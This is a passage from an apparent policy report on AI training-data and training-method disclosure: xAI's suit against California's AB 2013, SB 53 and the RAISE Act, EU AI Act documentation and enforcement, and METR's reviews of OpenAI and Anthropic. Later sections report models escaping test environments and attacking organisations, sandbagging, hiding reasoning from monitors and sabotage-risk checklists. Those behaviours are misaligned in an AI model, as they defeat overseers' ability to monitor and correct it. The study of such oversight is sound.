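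In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, the legal researcher Julius Hattingh (2026) accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets about training data but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. A developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Courts also protect specific instructions more readily than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy instructions directly.

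xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its secrets in two ways. In a per se taking, the government appropriates property outright, and the court doesn't weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. According to xAI, the right to exclude others is even more central to a trade secret than to land, so forced publication must also be a taking. Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade-secret case on this theory. It is an awkward fit, since publication extinguishes a secret without giving anyone else control of it.

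xAI's alternative claim is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that interferes with property so severely that the government must pay for it. Courts decide this by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978).

| Factor | xAI's argument | Hattingh's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | Rivals could fill gaps in their own data and replicate xAI's models | A high-level summary probably reveals too little to cause serious harm |
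| Character of the government's action | Consumers care how a model performs, so only competitors would benefit | Researchers and journalists could use the summaries to look for bias, outdated data and contaminated test results |
| Reasonable investment-backed expectations | xAI invested when state and federal law protected trade secrets | States have long required disclosures about products, and no tradition protects summaries of AI training data |

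### The precedents on expectations

The Court decided *Monsanto* on the third factor. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data about its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose such data. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking of the data Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted after Congress withdrew that promise, so disclosing that data was not a taking.

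In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block disclosures under the pesticide law because the company could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI argues that it needs an injunction because California provides no such remedy. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) incorrectly describes the Court as having struck down part of the pesticide law.

A more favourable precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists if doing so might reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because they had long been allowed to keep their ingredients secret. It also wanted the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying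 valuable secrets.

That decision doesn't bind courts in California, but Ninth Circuit decisions do. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. xAI's lawyers tried to distinguish AB 2013 from laws of that kind, under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs the information. AB 2013 requires all developers to publish and gives them no way to mark anything as confidential.

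The *Monsanto* distinction gives mixed results for xAI. The company began developing models in March 2023, about ten months before AB 2013 reached the legislature, and gave Grok-1 a limited release that November. Its claim to have expected secrecy is strongest for that model. Newsom had signed the law before xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. xAI could reply that the later models reuse data it chose earlier, but it would have to identify that data.

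### The ruling on trade secrets

California answered that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. On 4 March 2026 the federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had written it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* quotes his criticism of the company's "generalized, abstract pleading".

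xAI had described how AI companies in general compete over data without showing what was distinctive about its own. A company in this position has an obvious difficulty, since describing a secret in a public complaint would destroy it. But courts can accept confidential evidence under seal, and xAI itself cited orders protecting training data in other lawsuits. Bernal's ruling therefore leaves room for a better-supported claim.

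### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's right to stay silent as well as to speak. The outcome may depend on which test the courts apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.
- Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a law on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
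- Under the test from *Zauderer* (1985), the state can generally require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit had applied that test to a California law requiring social-media companies to report on their moderation policies. It also accused California of trying to influence Grok's opinions through its training data, and quoted a reference to data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" from the bill's legislative history.

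Bernal rejected both points at this stage. The phrase about biases came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute regulated what models could say. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For instance, a customer might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this reasoning.

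The judge applied *Central Hudson*, although he was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. Under that test he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state could have required less disclosure. That possibility was not enough for an injunction, but it makes the ruling weaker support for AB 2013 than its result suggests.

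Bernal was less receptive to the claim that the law is vague. xAI objected that it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and that a high-level summary could be "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal replied that the list of topics makes the requirement reasonably clear, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He left one real ambiguity to be resolved later. The statute sometimes refers to data used to "train" a system and sometimes to data used in its "development", which could be broader.

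### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Several groups filed briefs for California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked the court to apply *Zauderer*, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argued for a relaxed standard for factual information about commercial products.

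In another brief, AI researchers and two organisations connected the law to safety. They argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, which may hide illegal material or contaminated test results, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This argument gives California a broader justification than helping customers choose a product. But it somewhat overstates the need for training data information, since Treutlein's auditor identified three saboteurs from transcripts without seeing any training data.

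Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the result, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI could also invalidate other transparency laws. The effect on those laws would depend on the court's reasoning. If the court found only that AB 2013 requires more detail than consumers need, a state could still defend a narrower law about catastrophic risks. If it applied strict scrutiny to all compelled disclosures about AI models, most AI transparency laws would be at risk.

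### What a law on training methods would face

A law that made developers publish training recipes would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than AB 2013. Bernal doubted that xAI had identified a trade secret, but a developer could easily identify one in a recipe, such as a data-filtering procedure or the settings for RL. Publishing the secret would destroy its value, so the state would have to defend the law with arguments about the developer's expectations and the public benefit.

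*Monsanto* suggests that a law requiring developers to publish training methods should apply only to methods created after it passes. Developers would then know, when they invested in a method, that they might have to publish it. A state could also require publication as a condition of an optional benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, or it could compensate developers. Compensation could be expensive if a method had given a company a lead worth billions of dollars.

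A developer could also object on First Amendment grounds, arguing under *Central Hudson* that requiring publication is more extensive than necessary because showing the method confidentially to a regulator or auditor would serve the same purpose. Hattingh similarly concedes that, for AB 2013, controlled disclosure might satisfy some of the public's interest.

States can much more easily require developers to disclose individual facts about training. In its motion, xAI objects to several of AB 2013's questions only if they demand more than a yes or no. By the same reasoning, a state would not be taking a trade secret if it asked whether graders had access to a model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published more than that about their grading errors.

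### Redactions under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Other state laws avoid much of this conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. Neither law is designed to make developers publish their training methods.

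Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares SB 53 with the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before those amendments.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, and confidentiality required by law |
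| What the developer must say | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow | A description and justification, as far as possible |
| Who may see the full text | Nobody has a specific right to request it, but the developer must keep it for five years | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |

Hattingh studied these bills in September 2025, along with proposals in Illinois and Michigan, and warned that trade-secret claims could defeat their purpose. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include a method of testing for danger. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that a rival could reproduce after learning its basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good.

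Developers could also redact information that isn't a trade secret. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone disputes it, and the bills had no procedure for disputing a redaction. Even where officials could ask for the full text, nothing required them to ask or specified what they could do with it. Readers of Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview similarly couldn't judge whether the words missing from its passage on the grading error mattered.

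Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk. Developers would submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's response. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials contest secrecy claims.

The best argument for redaction clauses is that they help disclosure laws survive legal challenges, and a partly redacted safety plan is more useful than a complete one whose publication a court has blocked. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, calls such clauses a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim. Hattingh agrees that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from challenge than AB 2013, partly because they exempt trade secrets.

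This reply justifies an exemption but not unchecked redactions. A trade secret stays protected when an official reads it in confidence, so a right of review would add little legal risk. A duty to publish secrets in the public interest would add more, and it might also encourage developers to write vaguer plans. It therefore seems better to adopt Hattingh's review procedure first, although he considers his other proposal, the public-interest exception, more important.

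He favours the exception because he thinks generous exemptions will lead developers to expect permanent secrecy, making stricter laws harder to defend later. *Philip Morris* supports this concern, since the court there treated a history of secrecy almost as a promise. But *Monsanto* suggests that a legislature can change expectations for the future by changing the law. A state that waited several years might be unable to require disclosure of existing methods, but AI companies replace their methods quickly.

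### Confidential audits

States can also require a confidential audit of what a developer has withheld. The Illinois and Michigan bills that Hattingh studied would have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

Under the 2025 bills, the auditor's main task was to check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan. The auditor would need training records only if the developer had promised something about training in that plan. For example, if the developer had promised to keep chains of thought away from its graders, the auditor would have to inspect the graders' inputs or configurations. The auditor also had to consider whether redactions were proper, but Hattingh doubted that a private firm chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to resolve disputed trade secret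 claims.

Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, did not become law that year. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. A takings claim would have been difficult because a developer that objected to showing its training records could have gone without certification. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have specified which records a developer had to show an auditor.

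## Confidential documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers to record how they trained a model. Unlike California's AB 2013, which gives every reader the same summary, the Act gives each audience a different part of that record. Regulators can obtain an account of the training method, businesses that build on the model receive less, and the public receives a summary of the training data.

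The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that offer models capable of many kinds of task on the European market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released in the EU before the duties took effect. This grace period covers Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, but not Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which were released after the duties took effect.

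### What each audience receives

Article 53 of the Act sets out the duties, and two annexes list the minimum contents of the documentation.

| Recipient | When | Information about the model and its training | Source in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | On request | Training methodologies and techniques; key design choices, with reasons and assumptions; what the model is designed to optimise for; origin, selection and filtering of data; computing power, training time and energy use | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI, section 1 |
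| The same authorities, for models with systemic risk | On request | All of the above, plus test methods and results, adversarial testing, and changes to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning | Annex XI, section 2 |
| Downstream providers | When they intend to build the model into their own systems | Architecture, number of parameters, and the type, origin and curation of data | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
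| The public | On publication | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content | Article 53(1)(d) |

Annex XI requires more information about training methods than any of the American state laws. The required description of what the model is designed to optimise for could include its rewards in reinforcement learning. But the annex doesn't specify how detailed the documentation must be, or explicitly require providers to disclose whether graders read the model's chain of thought.

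Downstream providers are businesses that build someone else's model into their own products. Some of them compete with the developer, which may explain why Annex XII leaves out training techniques and computing power. Article 53 also lets the developer protect its trade secrets when it gives information to downstream providers.

The Commission adopted a template for the public summary in July 2025. Developers use it to list their main data collections (IDPC, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*) and to name the websites that supplied the most text. Large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content.

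Developers of open models can be exempt from documenting them for regulators and downstream providers. The exemption does not cover the public summary or models with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. It could still cover a strong model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

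6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, its developer could release the weights without having to document the training method for the AI Office.

### The documentation form and the model report

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code's chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act.

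The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that shows which recipients may see each entry. In the training section, developers give a general description of the main stages, the techniques and the key design choices. The recommended length is about 400 words for this description and another 200 for the reasons behind the choices. A completed form would therefore resemble the general account of training in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and give far less detail than a training recipe. Developers keep each version for ten years, and the AI Office can request more information than the form contains.

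The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a model report, which describes at a high level how the developer made the model, including its training method and data, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models. Most of the report is about risk, including the tests, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

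The developer sends this report unprompted by the time the model reaches the European market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The Code requires a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer can leave sensitive commercial information out of it.

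The chapter also requires developers to protect these models from theft and unauthorised access, including by their own staff. Each developer must specify which kinds of attacker its defences are meant to stop. The duty to protect models covers weights more clearly than algorithmic secrets, which an employee can memorise and take elsewhere.

### Three levels of access for external evaluators

Under the Code, independent external evaluators must also test a model with systemic risk. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that includes.

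*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level corresponds to one of the standards the Code uses to define "appropriate" and includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |
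| Access to the model | Queries before release, copies from different points in training, a version trained without refusals, raw chains of thought, and the ability to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, and filter responses | The model's internal activity, fine-tuning with any training objective, and full access to the filters |
| Information about training | Excluded sources, dual-use topics in the data, intended behaviour, and subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data sets and how the developer prepared them |
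| Other information | System prompt, available tools, statements about internal tests, and the design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, sampling settings and test methods | Full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, safety data, and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Exceptional gains, or release decisions that depend on the results |

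The levels combine current practice with an interpretation of the Code. For example, the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators chains of thought and lightly safeguarded versions of their models for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, because the cost and security risks are similar. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that companies may give evaluators more access than is publicly known.

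AL2 requires no more disclosure about training than AL1 because Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had told evaluators more than AL1 requires. They describe an intermediate option, in which a developer would disclose the proportion of dual-use material in its data and estimate how much of it had passed its filters. Without this option, AL2 reflects what companies currently accept more than what an evaluator needs, given how much access to training data helped Egler and colleagues' auditing agent.

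The levels also omit whether graders read the model's chains of thought during training, the fact that mattered most in the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator with AL1 access could read raw chains of thought without knowing this. Charnock and colleagues mention that a developer could disclose its techniques for making chains of thought faithful, but they include this in none of the three levels. A yes-or-no statement about the graders would be easy to add. OpenAI has already given METR a similar statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

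In practice, some evaluators have had less than AL1. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Extra documentation is little use on that schedule, because evaluators don't have time to read it and adapt their tests.

Deeper access creates security risks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, activity logs, on-site reading rooms for documents, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly achievable with these measures. The case for AL3 has less support because no external evaluator had yet tried that kind of access on a closed model.

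### How the Act protects the documents

Article 53(7) extends the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything regulators obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets. Those rules bind the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

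Despite the confidentiality rules in Article 78, authorities can exchange information and issue warnings, and they can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The article also keeps the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as the one for disclosures made in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing.

These rules create legal duties, but they don't show that the AI Office can resist a capable foreign intelligence service. The lawyers Suarez and Haie (2025) warn in *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* that cyberattacks, human error or weak safeguards at an authority could expose a company's secrets. They add that someone could combine several harmless-looking disclosures to reverse-engineer a product. Developers submit their documents through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission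 says ensures confidentiality. The documents also need protection after submission, when staff must store them and share them with experts.

The short descriptions in the Code may offer better protection than any of these measures. A thief who stole 400 words about training would learn little that a specialist couldn't guess. The risk would be greater if the AI Office used its power to request grader code, detailed settings or records of failed experiments.

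### The Commission's powers

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested and set a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model.

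The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, obstructs an evaluation or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if it shows that the breach was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

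### The requests since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published the legally required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

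Mondaq reports that the second set alone went to more than 30 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports lower figures from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received those on copyright and data. She said the Commission had also sent guidance on how external evaluations should work. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that she confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

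On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about specific incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the reports gave no overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

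The new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. A regulator can therefore use a company's voluntary disclosure to ask in confidence about causes that the company won't publish, such as a change in architecture.

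OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The publicly known questions are about incidents, testing, monitoring and data, and none requests a training algorithm or reward design.

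*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that a developer is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that interpretation, a developer could use a contained model internally for months without being subject to the documentation rules. However, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks arising from development, so the Commission may have a claim even before release.

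### Problems that nobody knows to ask about

Documentation records what a developer believes it did. If Anthropic or OpenAI had completed the Model Documentation Form before discovering its own grading errors, the form would probably have described the intended method and omitted the errors.

Developers must keep their documentation up to date, but the AI Office sees corrections to the form only if it asks for them. The Code requires an updated model report when new facts materially undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, but the developer judges whether they do. OpenAI concluded that its errors had probably done little damage, so it could reasonably have decided that no update was necessary.

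The AI Office could ask every provider a standard set of questions, such as whether any grader had received chains of thought, in what share of training, and how the provider had checked. Because negligent errors can lead to fines, asking how they had checked would also encourage companies to search their past training runs for errors, as OpenAI did. The AI Office can learn which questions to ask from published mistakes, but it will still miss kinds of error that no developer has disclosed.

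The AI Office can also learn of problems through a whistleblower tool, which lets employees report suspected breaches confidentially, and through complaints from downstream providers. Employees are more likely to know about a training error than downstream providers, who have no access to grader configurations.

The AI Office also needs people who can interpret what it receives. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it won't have to rely entirely on companies' statements. These environments could help the Commission test a finished model, but they wouldn't show how the developer trained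 it.

Several civil-society groups made a related criticism in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. The AI Office has not yet published any finding based on training documentation, so outsiders can't tell how well it would recognise a misleading answer.

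### Trade-secret objections

The industry objects mainly to the public summary. In 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that regulators should protect trade secrets "at all costs" and that the exact content of training data was highly sensitive. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) replied that the Act requires a summary, not the data itself.

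Open Future also argued that companies should justify each claim of secrecy separately. A data set that anyone can download is not secret, and a competitor can't reconstruct a private data set from a general description. The Trade Secrets Directive allows EU law to require disclosure of even real trade secrets in the public interest.

This reply is convincing for most of the public summary, although the name of an unusual data source could still help a rival. It is less convincing for Annex XI, because an unpublished training technique can easily be a real trade secret. The better reply there is that regulators must keep the information confidential, a protection that AB 2013 lacks. The security risk that Suarez and Haie describe still remains. They advise companies to label trade secrets clearly and to disclose no more of them than the law requires.

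### Signatories and refusals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, according to Arab 48. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and tell the AI Office how it intends to comply. This limits the effect of xAI's decision to sign only part of the Code. xAI agreed to send model reports that describe the training method, and Article 53 requires it to document that method even if it doesn't use the Code's form. Its choice suggests that it objects less to informing a regulator in confidence than to publishing information about its data in California.

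Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters more for safety, because Meta has not committed to sending the AI Office an unredacted model report by the time of release, or to following the Code's rules on external evaluators and minimum evaluation time. The AI Office would have to agree other arrangements with Meta or request the information under Article 91, possibly after the model was in use. The same applies to Chinese developers that have not signed.

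## METR's reviews of non-public evidence at four companies

Unlike the EU's AI Office, METR has no legal power to demand information, but several companies have voluntarily shown it non-public evidence about their training. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no fees for risk assessments but depends on companies for access.

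Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR went from reading written answers about one model to testing the most capable internal models at four companies. The companies' control over what METR could publish loosened for one report, then tightened again.

### The GPT-5 checklist

METR spent three weeks evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It wanted to know whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, mislead or sabotage its developers, or copy itself and survive without human help. METR couldn't rely on test scores alone, because a model might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It used an automated monitor to look for sandbagging in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But the monitor depended on the model's chain of thought, which would have been misleading if training had taught the model to conceal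 its plans.

METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said METR's results fitted the trend expected from the increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

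METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose any of the three risks. It thought that faking the results undetected would have required an unlikely leap in the model's abilities or a change in how faithfully it reasoned, and that OpenAI's answers made both less plausible. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says the checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

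The public received less information than METR did. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the published evaluation omitted some details and the specific language of the checklist, along with longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. The missing language could still matter to an outside reader, because "no direct training pressure" doesn't rule out indirect pressure from fine-tuning on an earlier model's outputs.

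METR also noted that if its evaluation had found a serious risk from internal use or theft of the weights, the best time to act would already have passed. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes the GPT-5 work as the inspiration for assessing whole companies periodically instead of assessing single models before release.

### What METR asked Anthropic

In October 2025, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe their report as practice for obligations that the company might later adopt. METR reproduced the checklist it had sent Anthropic, but not the answers. Several of the assumptions concerned training or architecture:

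- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to its safety thresholds.
- The model's chain of thought came from pretraining and from RL that rewarded results. Anthropic had not directly optimised the text to be understandable or to win people's approval, or penalised misaligned reasoning in it.
- The model did not do enough computation between one visible token and the next to reason about complex matters such as sandbagging.
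- The model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about, such as learning during use or a scratchpad shared by many copies.

An evaluator can ask a lot about training with this checklist, and a company could confirm every item without naming an algorithm, a setting or a data source.

METR also read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic had redacted technical details about how it filtered data, how it trained its models and how they differed across generations. METR judged that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors and would add little or nothing to transparency or safety.

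The redacted information that mattered most to METR's assessment was Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute from an earlier model to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped METR judge whether the newer models might have unexpected abilities. Anthropic explained how it made the estimate, but METR couldn't directly verify the figure.

METR tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If one in ten relevant employees knows of a training error that contradicts the company's answer, a single randomly chosen interviewee has a 90% chance of not knowing about it. With ten interviewees, the chance that none of them knows is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

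Asking for more detail was more productive, since it led Anthropic to correct its first answer about pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes how METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and sent the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

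One remaining objection concerned training. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and capabilities were similar enough to those of Opus 4.5. METR, which had learned privately what had changed, replied that the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers therefore learned that METR doubted the comparison, but not what Anthropic had changed. During Anthropic's review of the text, METR reworded one point to reveal less about these changes.

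METR also asked about the tasks and scoring used in RL. Anthropic had used a language model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments, and that people had done a basic check for signs that these were more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, although it wanted the scan to consider more explicitly what the scoring rewarded. METR reported receiving information about the scans, but not inspecting the environments itself.

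Private answers sometimes reduced METR's confidence in other evidence. Anthropic disclosed problems with how it had run SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, and said Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to conceal its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments.

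In its review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the larger of its two grading errors, which had also affected Opus 4.6. METR's published review doesn't mention this error, and Anthropic could have revealed it in its answers only if it already knew about it.

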